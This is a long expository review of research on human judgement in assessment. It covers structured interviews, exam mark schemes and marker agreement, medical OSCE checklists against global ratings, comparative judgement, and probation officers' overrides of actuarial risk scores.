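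Dana and colleagues recommend against using unstructured interviews for screening. Their experiments support this best where a good record already exists, as it does for students' grades. An employer hiring someone for a first job may have no such record for the interview to distract from, and an average validity of .19 is low but not zero. The harm also depends on the interviewer combining all the information mentally. If a clerk instead gives the interview rating a small fixed weight, a worthless interview can do little damage.

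### The Israeli army interview

Daniel Kahneman describes a compromise between structure and intuition in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In 1955, the Israeli army asked him to design an interview for recruits to combat units. Its interviewers talked to each recruit for 15 or 20 minutes and formed a general impression, which had proved almost useless for predicting how he would do. Kahneman, who had read Meehl's book, picked six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each, such as how many jobs the recruit had held and how often he saw friends. Interviewers had to rate each trait from 1 to 5 before moving on to the next, so that a good first impression would not influence every rating. A formula would then combine the six ratings.

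The interviewers complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots, so he gave way on one point. After completing the six ratings, they could close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier, and give an overall rating from 1 to 5.

After several hundred interviews, he compared the ratings with reports from the soldiers' commanders. The sum of the six ratings predicted performance much better than the old interviews had. To his surprise, the overall rating did just as well as the sum, and he gave it the same weight as the other six together. He concluded that intuition can be useful if it comes after a disciplined collection of facts and separate ratings.

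The story is plausible but weak as evidence. Kahneman wrote it more than 50 years later and gives no correlations, so readers can't judge how close the two methods were or how much chance affected the results. The new interview also differed from the old one in its questions, its ratings and its use of a formula, and any of these could have produced the improvement.

Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the overall rating added anything to the sum of the trait ratings, because an interviewer who has just rated six traits will base an overall rating largely on them. If the sum and the overall rating each correlate .30 with performance and .80 with each other, weighting them equally raises the correlation with performance only to .30 × √(2/1.80), or about .32.

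Later studies disagree about how well delayed intuition works. Yu and Kuncel's psychologists also gave their overall ratings after rating separate qualities, but the plain sum of those ratings predicted better. In the five small studies of sex offenders, assessors first rated a fixed list of items, and their overall judgments predicted about as well as the sum of those items. The army's formula gave the overall rating half the total weight, and Meijer and colleagues warn that giving such a rating a high weight can reduce accuracy.

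## Marking essays and exams with rubrics

Kahneman could check his interviewers' ratings against reports from the soldiers' commanders. Essay examiners usually have no such check, because nothing that happens later can show that a 7 should have been an 8. Researchers therefore ask whether different markers give the same work the same score, and whether the scores reflect the skill the exam is meant to measure. Most of the research is about agreement between markers, which is much easier to study.

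### One answer marked three ways

Suppose an exam offers six marks for explaining why an earthquake can kill more people in a poor country than one of the same strength in a rich country. One student writes: "Houses in poor countries are often built cheaply, so they fall down when the ground shakes. There are few hospitals, so people die who could have been saved. The houses matter most, because a hospital can't help someone who was crushed straight away."

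English exam boards call their rubrics mark schemes. *The usefulness of detailed marks within the levels of levels-based mark schemes* distinguishes points-based schemes, which list statements that earn marks, from levels-based ones, which describe levels of quality. The table shows three invented schemes applied to the student's answer.

| Mark scheme | What the examiner decides | Mark out of 6 |
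|---|---|---|
| Points for listed content | One mark for each of these causes: weak buildings, crowded housing, few hospitals, blocked roads, few rescue teams, no earthquake drills. The answer has two of them. | 2 |
| Levels for each criterion | Knowledge: "some relevant causes" earns 2 out of 3. Argument: "weighs causes against each other" earns 3 out of 3. | 5 |
| A single overall level | "A sound explanation with limited detail" (3 or 4 marks) fits better than "a full and convincing explanation" (5 or 6 marks). | 4 |

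The last sentence is the best in the answer, but it earns nothing under the points scheme because it adds no new cause. With a single overall level, examiners use what *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* calls best fit, so each examiner must decide privately how far a good argument makes up for thin knowledge. The two-criterion scheme settles that in advance by giving each criterion three marks.

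An examiner who likes the student's argument may also become generous about the knowledge and give it a 3. This is a halo effect, where an impression of one quality affects the scores for others. Separate criteria don't prevent it. Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023), in *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*, report that raters with detailed rubrics still tend to score separate features from their overall impression, especially ideas and structure. When examiners give only a single overall level, the halo can't be detected because there are no separate scores to compare. A list of points leaves less room for it, but impressions can still carry over from one answer to the next. Partly for this reason, Ofqual's *Review of Literature on Item-level Marking Research* (2014) recommends giving the questions on a script to different examiners.

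Examiners also differ in severity. A lenient one might read "people die who could have been saved" as a reference to rescue teams and award a third point, while a severe one might never give the top level for argument. The correlation between their marks won't show this difference if each examiner is equally lenient or severe with every candidate.

Examiners who are equally strict can still disagree about borderline essays. They have to decide, for example, how many causes turn "some" into "a range". Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019) gives a similar example, in which an essay falls between "clear" and "detailed" knowledge, and some examiners give it 7 and others 8. It would be hard to call either mark an error. A points list has fewer such borderlines, but examiners can still disagree about whether a student's wording matches a listed point.

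### Markers with and without rubrics

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) gave 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 distinguished readers, including English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, to see how they would grade without criteria. The readers could choose from nine grades, and 94% of the papers received at least seven of them. No paper received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers' grades was .31.

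The spread of grades exaggerates the disagreement, because a few odd grades among 53 readers are enough to cover the whole scale. The correlation between readers is a fairer summary, but at .31 it is still very low. By the square-root rule for reliability, one reader's grades could correlate at most about .56 with any standard of quality. But the readers' grades had something in common. If .31 is typical of all the pairs, the average grade from 53 readers would have a reliability of about .96, so another 53 readers of the same kind would put the papers in nearly the same order.

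More than half the variation in grades came from random error or the tastes of individual readers. Most of the systematic differences came from five schools of thought, whose members, according to Bouwer and colleagues, cared most about ideas, form, style, mechanics or wording. A reader who cares most about ideas and one who cares most about spelling will disagree about a clever, badly spelled essay, however carefully they read it. A rubric can settle that kind of disagreement by fixing how much each quality counts. In 1966 Diederich himself published a scale with separate criteria for student essays, and Haswell's *Paul B. Diederich?* discusses it. A rubric can do less about random error, since two people can read the same criterion and still see different things in the essay.

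The standard review of whether rubrics help is *The use of scoring rubrics*, by Jonsson and Svingby (2007), which covers 75 studies. They concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they score criteria separately, are specific to the task, and come with sample answers or training for markers. They did not find that using a rubric is enough to make a judgment valid. *A review of rubric use in higher education* likewise found that rubrics can lead markers to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, and called for more attention to validity.

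### Separate criteria or an overall score

Drawing on Jonsson and Svingby, HEQCO (2020), an Ontario agency for higher education, advises that scoring each criterion separately is often more accurate for individual students, while overall scores are easier and cheaper for describing a whole population. Direct comparisons have produced mixed results. Schoonen (2005) and Barkaoui (2007) found that markers agreed more when giving overall scores. Klein and colleagues (1998) found more agreement with separate scores, but they were scoring science tasks.

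In one of Bouwer and colleagues' experiments, 36 university students untrained in marking scored persuasive letters by Dutch primary pupils. Some gave an overall score from 1 to 10 with five aspects of writing in mind. Others checked each letter for 15 features, such as a formal salutation, and adding up the ticks took no judgment. A third group placed each letter on a scale with five sample letters along it. All three methods put the letters in a broadly similar order, so they were measuring much the same thing. Scores were most dependable with the sample letters, varying less between raters and depending less on which letter a pupil had written. The sample letters served the same purpose as the sample answers on an interview scale. The experiment is more relevant to ordinary teachers than to exam boards, which train their examiners.

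In a newer study, *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026), experienced examiners marked 150 essays from GCSE English, an exam students in England take at 16. The normal mark scheme has two criteria, one for content and organization and one for technical accuracy. Examiners choose a level for each, then a precise mark within it. In the study, ten examiners chose only the levels, which added up to a score out of 10, and five of the ten marked each essay. The table compares their scores with the marks the essays had received in the real exam. The last column gives the correlation with the same students' marks for a similar essay in another exam paper.

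| Method | Minutes per essay | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed marks, one examiner | 8.9 | .61 to .73 (from other studies) | .63 |
| Levels only, one examiner | 3.1 | .63 | .62 |
| Levels only, two examiners | 6.3 | .78 | .68 |
| Levels only, three examiners | 9.4 | .84 | .71 |
| Levels only, five examiners | 15.7 | .90 | .73 |

Choosing a precise mark within each level took most of the time and made no visible difference to how well the marks predicted the other essay. For about the same effort, a board could have three examiners choose only levels and get marks that predict significantly better. The times are not quite comparable, since the detailed marking took place in a live exam and the levels-only marking in an experiment with nothing at stake for the students. Both methods also used two criteria, so we can't tell whether a single overall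 level would have done as well. Meadows and Billington reviewed the older research in 2005 and reported that several examiners marking by overall impression could be more reliable than one examiner scoring separate criteria, as the formula for averaging judges would predict.

### Marking consistency in England

Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, has far more data on agreement than any of these experiments. Examiners there mark about 15 million scripts in three months. Exam boards check their marking with "seeds", answers that senior examiners have already marked. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million comparisons, nearly all from seeds, in *Marking consistency metrics* (2018). They estimated the probability that a student would get the "definitive" grade, the one based on the senior examiners' marks. It ranged from .96 for a mathematics qualification to .52 for one in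 English language and literature. In every qualification, the probability of getting either the definitive grade or one next to it was above .95.

These chances also depend on how many marks each grade covers. Suppose a grade runs from 50 to 60 marks, and examiners' marks follow a bell curve around the definitive mark with a standard deviation of 4. A student whose definitive mark is 55 will get the right grade about 79% of the time, and one whose definitive mark is 50 only about half the time. If the grade ran from 45 to 65, the student on 55 would get it about 99% of the time, with no change in the marking. An exam that spreads students' marks widely can therefore award dependable grades even if its examiners are fairly inconsistent.

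*Marking consistency studies*, by another Ofqual team (Holmes, Morin and colleagues), avoided this problem by comparing marks directly. Teams of up to eight examiners marked the same 100 scripts from each of 23 papers. The table gives the standard deviation and the average of the differences between the examiners' marks and the lead examiner's, as percentages of the marks available on the paper. (A levels are exams for 18-year-olds, and an AS covers roughly the first half of an A level.) The last column uses Rhead and colleagues' data to average all single papers in the subject.

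| Papers re-marked | Spread around the lead examiner | Average leniency (+) or severity (−) | Chance of the definitive grade on one paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics GCSE (3) | 1.8 to 2.0% | −0.5 to +0.2% | .88 |
| Biology GCSE (3) | 4.0 to 4.5% | −0.4 to +2.0% | .79 |
| Economics A level (2) | 7.6 to 9.6% | +0.6 to +2.6% | .58 |
| English language GCSE (4) | 6.3 to 11.7% | +0.5 to +5.2% | .52 |
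| English literature GCSE (4) | 8.9 to 14.3% | −6.3 to +7.0% | .51 |
| English literature AS (4) | 9.8 to 15.8% | −1.8 to +9.5% | .51 |
| History AS (3) | 10.2 to 14.8% | +2.1 to +11.2% | .51 |

On a history paper with 60 marks, a spread of 14.8% is about nine marks. On another history paper, the whole team gave an average of 11% more than the lead examiner. The team may have been lenient, but the re-marking took place about eight months after the exam, and Holmes and colleagues couldn't rule out that some lead examiners had drifted from their earlier standard.

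Team leaders' marks were only slightly closer to the lead examiner's than ordinary examiners' marks were, differing by 6.6% on average compared with 7.4%, and both groups were 2% too lenient. Splitting each script among several examiners, which stops one person's severity from affecting the whole paper, would have reduced the spread by about 15% in English language but only 2% in mathematics.

The two Ofqual studies ranked papers very similarly, with a correlation of .94 between their measures of spread, but the differences in marks were about a third larger in the re-marking study. Boards rarely choose very awkward answers as seeds, so the seed data probably make marking look better than it is. Examiners in the re-marking study knew that no student's grade depended on their marks, and may have taken less care. The true figure probably lies between the two.

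### Why short questions produce more agreement

A mathematics question usually has only a few correct answers, so the mark scheme can list them, but no scheme can list every good essay on Macbeth. Examiners have to decide how a general description applies to an essay that the scheme's author never imagined, and they may reasonably disagree. Ofqual found that agreement between examiners essentially falls as the share of essay questions in a subject's papers rises.

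There is also a purely arithmetical reason. Holmes and colleagues noticed that examiners' disagreement on a question is roughly proportional to the marks it carries. Suppose the standard deviation is always 15% of the marks available. On one essay worth 40 marks, it will be 6 marks. On ten short questions worth 4 marks each, it will be 0.6 marks per question, and because independent errors partly cancel, the total for the paper will be

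0.6 × √10 = 1.9 marks

The examiners are just as erratic on each question, but the paper's total is three times as consistent. Adding the marks together only reduces errors that vary from question to question, so it doesn't correct for a severe examiner who marks all ten answers.

Better wording in mark schemes can make essay marking more reliable, within limits. Ofqual's *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* identifies clarity, without unnecessary complication, as perhaps the most consistent influence of mark schemes on reliability. But Pinot de Moira (2013), in *Features of a Levels-Based Mark Scheme and their Effect on Marking Reliability*, traced most of the variation to peculiarities of individual answers that nobody writing a mark scheme can foresee.

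### When agreement comes at the cost of validity

After publishing the consistency studies, Ofqual asked exam boards to consider changing their questions and mark schemes (*Opportunities for improving quality of marking*). The easiest way to raise agreement is to drop the kinds of questions that examiners mark differently, for example by using only multiple-choice questions. Ofqual doubts that such questions can test whether a student can construct an argument, and Rhead and colleagues warn against letting consistency figures decide what kind of exam students take.

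The earthquake question shows what a board could lose. Say that the skill it wants to measure is half knowledge and half argument, and that the two correlate .30 among students. Scores for knowledge have a reliability of .90 and scores for argument only .50, and the errors in the two are unrelated. If each true quality has a variance of 1, the skill has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × .30 = 2.6. The errors add .11 for knowledge and 1 for argument, so the total score has a variance of 3.71. The correlations with the skill are then

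both criteria: √(2.6 / 3.71) = .84

knowledge only: √.90 × 1.3 / √2.6 = .76

Dropping the argument criterion raises reliability from .70 to .90 but makes the marks a worse measure of the skill. An exam board that looked only at agreement would count the change as a success.

The usual reply is that unreliable scores can't be valid either, and in the same example the board would do better to drop the argument scores if their reliability were below about .37, because they would add more noise than information. It would also do better to drop them if knowledge and argument correlated above about .67, because the knowledge scores would then provide most of the information about argument. So a narrow rubric can be the better one, but the board has to know how the qualities are related, and it can't learn that from examiners' agreement on the final marks. A second examiner is often a better solution.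 Averaging two independent sets of marks for both criteria would bring reliability to .82 and the correlation with the skill to .91.

Walland and Benton's results fit this. Going from one examiner to five raised the correlation with the other essay from .62 to .73, almost exactly the increase expected from removing random error. More agreement did mean better measurement there, because it came from adding examiners without changing the criteria. But the boards had marked the other essay with the same criteria, so both marks would miss any quality absent from the mark scheme, and the correlation couldn't reveal the omission.

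Examiners can also agree because they all respond to something that should count less or not at all. Essays on the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, received six separate scores and an overall one. The scores correlated highly, which researchers attributed largely to essay length. Length can be a sign of fluency, but markers who reward it under every heading will agree without having judged each quality separately.

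Even if raters agree perfectly about an essay, their agreement doesn't show how well the student writes in general. A student who answers a question on Lady Macbeth might have done worse on one about Macduff, or on a hotter day. Bouwer and colleagues note that checklists are especially prone to this problem because their items are so closely tied to one task. A rater can tick "mentions the eight points already collected" very consistently, but the tick has little to do with how the child would write a different letter.

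## Checklists against experts' overall ratings and comparisons

Medical schools also score people with checklists written for a single task. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move through a series of timed stations. At one they might question an actor playing a patient, and at the next stitch a wound in artificial skin. An examiner watches and scores them by ticking off listed actions, such as washing hands or asking about allergies, by giving an overall (global) rating, or by doing both. Designers of these exams expected lists of specific actions to reduce disagreement between examiners.

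In this research, a "global rating scale" can include more than one rating. *Measuring competence in central venous catheterization*, a review of tests on placing a tube in a large vein, uses the term both for scales that rate an overall impression and for scales that rate separate aspects of performance. Surgical exams often use the second kind. A surgeon rates a few broad qualities, such as care with tissue and economy of movement, from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of those ratings. Some studies that compare checklists with global ratings are therefore comparing many narrow criteria with a few broad ones.

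### Surgeons rating surgeons

Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents, from their first to their sixth year of training, on eight 15-minute simulated operations. Two surgeons scored each operation. One filled in a checklist for that operation and then a global rating scale, and the other used only the global rating scale.

Across the eight stations, score reliability was .79 for the checklists, .89 for the global ratings that followed a checklist, and .85 for the global ratings alone. With checklists, the exam would need about 12 similar stations to reach .85 and about 17 to reach .89. The checklists alone accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeons' global ratings raised this to 71%. Predicting independent evaluations of the finished operations gave very similar results. Filling in a checklist first did not make the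 global ratings more reliable or more valid.

Part of the gap in reliability probably comes from the design of the scales. Each operation had its own checklist, while the global scale could stay the same, which makes it easier for a resident's global scores to agree from station to station. Level of training is an imperfect standard for judging validity. An examiner can often tell a sixth-year resident from a first-year by age or manner, and ratings that merely followed seniority would look valid. The evaluations of the finished operations are better evidence because they concern the work itself.

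### How a checklist can rank a student above a doctor

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students, 14 family-practice residents and 14 practising family physicians. Each of them held 15-minute interviews with two actors. The physicians scored significantly higher than the students and residents on the global ratings but significantly lower on the checklists.

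A checklist can score a student above an experienced doctor who handles the case better. Suppose a man comes in with a swollen, painful calf, and the checklist gives one point for each of ten questions. A student asks nine of them in the order she learned them and scores 9, but doesn't notice that he has just come off a twelve-hour flight. An experienced doctor hears about the flight, asks about earlier blood clots and breathlessness, arranges a scan, and uses the rest of the time to explain to him what she suspects. She scores 4 because she asked only four of the ten questions.

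The checklist gives each question the same value whatever the candidate already knows. Once the doctor suspected a clot, most of the remaining questions were worth little to her, but a rule that only adds up points can't account for that. The example counts against lists that reward thoroughness for its own sake. A better list could avoid some of the problem by giving more points to the questions that matter most, or by crediting the candidate for recognizing the clot.

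The study by Hodges and colleagues is small, and its physicians did not reach the right diagnosis significantly more often than the students. So we can't tell whether the examiners rated the physicians higher for better medicine or just for a more practised manner.

Later research has been more favorable to checklists. Ilgen and colleagues (2015) reviewed 45 studies that had used both checklists and global rating scales on simulated medical tasks, about half of them in surgery. Examiners agreed with each other about equally well on checklists (.81) and global scales (.78), and the two scores correlated .76. Global scales were still more consistent from one station to another (.80 compared with .69). The two methods were usually about equally good at distinguishing more experienced candidates from less experienced ones.

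More recent results from 27 exam stations for first- to fourth-year internal medicine residents are similar. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations, and only one station showed a rise in ratings but not in checklist scores. But fourth-year residents may still be learning to be thorough, so these results don't rule out a reversal among practising physicians.

How well a checklist works seems to depend largely on whether there is only one right way to do the task. Surgeons scrub their hands and put on gowns and gloves in a fixed sequence, and skipping a step is a mistake for surgeons and students alike. In *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing*, observers using a 22-item list agreed almost perfectly (.99), and the scores separated novices from more experienced people. Graded items may help too. *Objective structured assessment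 of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on an ultrasound scan of a healthy person's heart. The checklist, which had five levels per item instead of two, was more reliable than the global rating.

Emergencies are less predictable. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared scores for the same performances from a checklist, a scale for nine broad competencies, and a global rating. The checklist had poor reliability and correlated only .19 with the global rating, while the competency scale correlated .85. But *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating* found that checklists and global ratings performed alike on simulated emergencies with children, with agreement between examiners above .90 for both. Results evidently also depend on how the checklist is written and tested and how the examiners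 are trained.

Many medical schools use both methods, scoring candidates with a checklist but using examiners' overall ratings to set the pass mark. In one common procedure, the pass mark for a station is the average checklist score of the candidates whom examiners rated borderline overall.

### Choosing the better of two scripts

Examiners can also judge whole pieces of work without scoring them. In comparative judgement, several judges each pick the better essay from many pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who suggested in 1927 that people are more consistent when they compare things than when they rate them one at a time. The method also removes differences in severity between judges, because a judge who finds both essays poor still has to choose one.

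The usual model is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives every essay a strength, so that if essay A has strength a and essay B has strength b,

chance that a judge prefers A to B = a / (a + b)

Suppose judges compare A and B six times and prefer A four times. They also compare B with C six times and prefer B four times, and compare A with C five times and prefer A four times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these choices exactly:

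A against B: 4 / (4 + 2) = 2/3

B against C: 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3

A against C: 4 / (4 + 1) = 4/5

Real choices never fit so neatly, so a computer looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Researchers usually report the logarithms of these strengths. The model could have placed A above C even if nobody had compared the two, because A is twice as strong as B and B is twice as strong as C. With 564 essays there are 158,766 possible pairs, but judges need to see only a small fraction of them.

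The model also adjusts for the strength of the opposing essays. A new essay that wins half its comparisons with A gets a strength of 4, while one that wins half its comparisons with C gets 1. However, the model places all essays on a single scale. If one judge cares most about ideas and another about spelling, it treats their disagreement as noise, although it can flag a judge whose choices differ unusually from the others'.

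### How many comparisons are enough

The reliability of such a scale is the share of variation in the essays' scores that reflects real differences rather than error. It depends heavily on the number of comparisons. Verhavert and colleagues (2019) pooled 49 assessments and found that each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of .70, an average of 17 for .80, and 26 to 37 for .90.

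The most recent large analysis, Kinnear, Jones and Davies's *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025), is somewhat more lenient. They analysed 101 datasets from a range of disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per piece of work are generally sufficient, but they also recommend aiming for a reliability of .80 instead of the customary .70. Other researchers, working from simulations, recommend 41 comparisons. The right number depends on how much the essays differ in quality, because judges need very few comparisons to separate an excellent essay from a terrible one.

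Adaptive pairing seemed to offer a way to save judges' time. A computer uses the results so far to pair essays of similar quality, so judges face fewer obvious choices. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, reported a reliability of .97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges. But the resulting scores correlated only .63 with examiners' marks for the same essays.

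Tom Bramley, a researcher at an exam board in Cambridge, argued that adaptive pairing makes reliability look better than it is. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that it can produce reliability figures above .80 from random data. If all the essays are equally good and the judges choose at random, some essays will win their first few comparisons by luck, and the computer will then pair them with other lucky essays. They go on winning about half the time, but against opponents that the model rates highly, so they keep their high scores. They rarely meet the unlucky essays at the bottom, which would beat them half the time and expose the mistake. The scores end up widely spread, and the usual reliability formula counts much of that spread as real differences in quality.

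A trial with 150 English essays from the GCSE exam confirmed the problem. The reported reliability was .97 with adaptive pairs and .72 with random ones. When judges compared every possible pair within a subset of the essays, the corrected figure for the adaptive method was .84. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used the same data and found that scores from random pairs predicted students' other English results better than scores from adaptive pairs. If adaptive pairing had really raised reliability from .72 to .97, its scores would almost certainly have predicted those results better.

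### Comparing against marking many times

Benton and Gallacher also asked why comparative judgement works. Seventeen examiners had separately marked the 150 essays in the ordinary way. For each pair that a judge had compared in the random-pairs trial, the researchers counted the essay that one of these examiners had marked higher as the winner. They then fitted the same model to these artificial choices.

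These artificial comparisons predicted students' other English results about as well as the real ones, so putting two essays side by side did not visibly improve anyone's judgment. Each essay's score drew on the judgments of about 13 people, and the model removed differences in how severely they marked and how much of the mark range they used. Real comparisons predicted better than one examiner's marks and about as well as the average of two examiners' marks. The average of all 17 examiners' marks predicted best, better than even the principal examiner's marks.

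Holmes, Black and Morin reached a compatible result with history essays in *Rank ordering versus marking*. Twelve to 15 examiners judged 60 answers to each of three questions, once by comparing pairs and once by putting all 60 in order. Instead of a mark scheme, they used a one-page diagram of the qualities of a good answer, including some not in the mark schemes. Six to eight examiners per question, including some of the same people, also marked the answers with the ordinary mark scheme. Examiners were no less consistent when they used the looser criteria. The three methods produced similar orders, with correlations between .84 and .94. They also predicted students' marks on their other history paper about equally well, with average correlations of .56 to .58, so the looser criteria did not visibly improve the scores.

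It is also unclear how much marking and comparing differ in practice. Walland and Benton told the judges in their 2026 trial that gut reaction was fine and that they should not re-mark the essays. The *Editorial* (2022) in an exam board's research journal mentions judges who had received similar instructions but could compare two scripts only by marking both.

### Why these results fit the record on prediction

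Experts have an easier job in these comparisons than in most of the prediction studies. A surgeon who rates an operation has just watched it, whereas the parole interviewers in Pennsylvania had to forecast what a prisoner would do over the following year. Experts in the prediction studies were often useful observers too, like the pathologists who rated the Hodgkin's biopsies.

Most of these methods also use a rule to combine the judgments at the end. The surgeons' ratings from eight stations go into one total, and no committee was asked to discuss the eight operations and form a view of each resident. The Bradley–Terry model combines several hundred choices by history examiners. In Sawyer's scheme, this approach is closest to trait ratings.

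Much of the reliability also comes from pooling ratings across stations, which helps for the same reason that averaging several judges does. If eight stations together give a reliability of .85, a global rating from a single station has a reliability of only about .41, about the same as a traditional admissions interview.

One step remains holistic. Within a station, the surgeon combines everything she has seen into one or a few broad ratings, and in Regehr's study this did better than adding up ticks. But she could consider anything she saw, while the checklist counted only the items on it, so the two methods did not use the same evidence. The few studies in which experts beat formulas had the same weakness.

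A fairer test would compare an overall rating with the sum of the same examiner's ratings of separate qualities. The emergency-care study comes close. Its nine-item scale and global rating had nearly the same correlation with a test of the candidates' knowledge (.24 and .27), while the checklist's correlation of .14 was not statistically significant. On this evidence, adding up an expert's ratings loses little accuracy if the ratings cover broad qualities, but replacing those qualities with small actions that are easy to tick off loses more. However, a knowledge test is only a rough standard for practical skill, and one study isn't enough to establish how broad a criterion should be.

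### The cost in expert time

Regehr and colleagues' exam took 106 hours of station time for 53 residents, so even one surgeon per station would have been expensive. Checklists are cheaper for large exams because trained actors or other non-doctors can complete many of them. The evidence for global ratings comes mainly from experts, so it doesn't show that an actor's overall impression would be as good. But someone has to write and test a new checklist for every task, while one global scale can serve for many.

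Comparative judgement takes less time per decision than marking but requires many more decisions. Benton and Gallacher's judges took 3.5 minutes per comparison, while marking an essay took about 7 minutes. Comparing each of 150 essays 17 times requires 1,275 comparisons, because each comparison covers two essays. That is about 74 hours of work, compared with about 17.5 hours for marking each essay once.

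It is fairer to compare how long each method takes to reach the same accuracy, and the studies disagree on this. In Benton and Gallacher's data, comparisons took about 23.5 minutes per essay and predicted about as well as two examiners' marks, which took 14 minutes. Holmes and colleagues estimated that comparisons could match two examiners in 12.5 minutes per answer instead of 30. They based this estimate on the fewest comparisons that would have been enough, five per answer, which is close to the point where the model breaks down. Neither team timed the marking directly. Benton and Gallacher relied on examiners' recollections, and Holmes and colleagues assumed that marking takes about as long as putting answers in order.

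Sample texts may provide the benefits of comparison with less work. In *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024) had university students judge 183 texts in which Belgian primary pupils described a school to an alien. Two students placed each text on a scale with five sample texts, while two groups of six, one trained and one untrained, compared pairs of texts. Each student worked for about four hours.

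| Method | Total hours | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Sample texts, one rater | 4 | .84 |
| Sample texts, two raters | 8 | .91 |
| Comparing pairs, six trained judges | 24 | .82 |
| Comparing pairs, six untrained judges | 24 | .79 |

The result for sample texts depends on two raters, who may have agreed unusually well by chance. The calculation also ignored any difference in how harshly they scored, and they placed more of the texts near the middle of the scale than the judges who compared pairs. Still, scores from the two methods correlated .81 to .87, so raters with sample texts measured much the same thing in a third of the time.

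Comparisons also leave less of a record. *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* (2022) lists this among their main disadvantages, since teachers can't see where a student lost marks or judge whether a result is worth challenging. A scale built from one year's essays ranks those essays only against each other, so to keep its standard steady, an exam board has to link each year's scale to the last. One proposal is to have many judges use comparisons once to choose and rank a set of sample texts. Individual teachers can then mark new work against the samples, but only on the same kind of task.

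## When experts override a risk score

Most studies that compare experts with rules let one or the other decide. Courts, prisons and probation offices more often use both. Staff calculate a score by a fixed rule, and an expert may then override the result in a particular case, replacing it with their own. In Sawyer's scheme this is clinical synthesis, and Meijer and colleagues expected it to be more accepted than a rule alone but less accurate. Researchers can test the expectation about accuracy using records of overrides, which preserve both the rule's result and the expert's.

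### How an officer changes a risk level

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) describes the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), the actuarial tool that US federal probation officers use. An officer scores 15 items about a person's criminal history, work and education, drug and alcohol use, social life and attitudes, then adds up the points for a total of 0 to 18. Up to 5 points means low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high. People at higher levels get closer supervision.

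Suppose a man convicted of fraud has 5 points, but his officer thinks his drug use makes him riskier than that. She can write a justification for supervising him at the moderate level, which her supervisor has to approve. This is a discretionary override. Officers can also make policy overrides for certain groups, such as people convicted of sex offences or people with severe mental illness. Under judicial policy, overrides should be rare.

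Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, trace the override to researchers who favoured actuarial tools but also saw value in clinical judgment. Those researchers proposed it in 1990 as a compromise between the two.

### The broken-leg argument

Meehl made the classic case for overrides in his 1954 book. In his example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula. It could hardly have included broken legs, because too few people in the data would have had one to estimate a weight.

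The broken leg justifies an exception because it is easy to verify and almost determines the outcome by itself. Some facts about offenders come close to meeting both conditions. In Minnesota, committees assign risk levels to sex offenders before their release and may consider a prisoner's stated intention to reoffend or a debilitating illness, according to Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism*. Drug use is a much weaker reason to override a score, since it is common among people on probation and the PCRA score already includes it.

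Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied in 1989 that clinicians who are free to make exceptions find too many of them. Suppose a rule makes yes-or-no forecasts and gets 750 out of 1,000 right. Twenty of the cases involve a real broken leg, and the rule is wrong about 19 of those. An officer who overrides only these 20 corrects 19 mistakes and makes one, so 768 forecasts are right. If she also overrides 100 cases in which the supposed broken leg has no bearing on the outcome, she corrects about 25 forecasts and spoils about 75. The total falls to 718, which is worse than if she had never overridden the rule. Overriding about 36 such false broken legs would cancel the gain from the 20 real ones.

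### Overrides in US federal supervision

Cohen and colleagues followed 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the PCRA for 27,480 of them, or 10.6%, and about 99% of these overrides raised the person's risk level. The new levels predicted arrests over the next two years less accurately than the original ones, though they should have been more accurate if the officers had noticed real dangers that the tool missed.

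| Type of override | People | At the highest level afterwards | Rearrested within two years | AUC, original level | AUC, new level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 93% | 13.6% | .66 | .51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 70% | 23.8% | .63 | .60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 31% | 15.0% | .67 | .63 |
| All | 27,480 | 62% | 15.0% | .67 | .56 |

The fall to .51 for sex offences was almost inevitable, because officers put 93% of this group at the highest level, and a scale that gives nearly everyone the same value can't rank them. Discretionary overrides, in which officers judged individuals, reduced the AUC only from .67 to .63. The overall fall to .56 is therefore a poor measure of how well officers judge individual cases.

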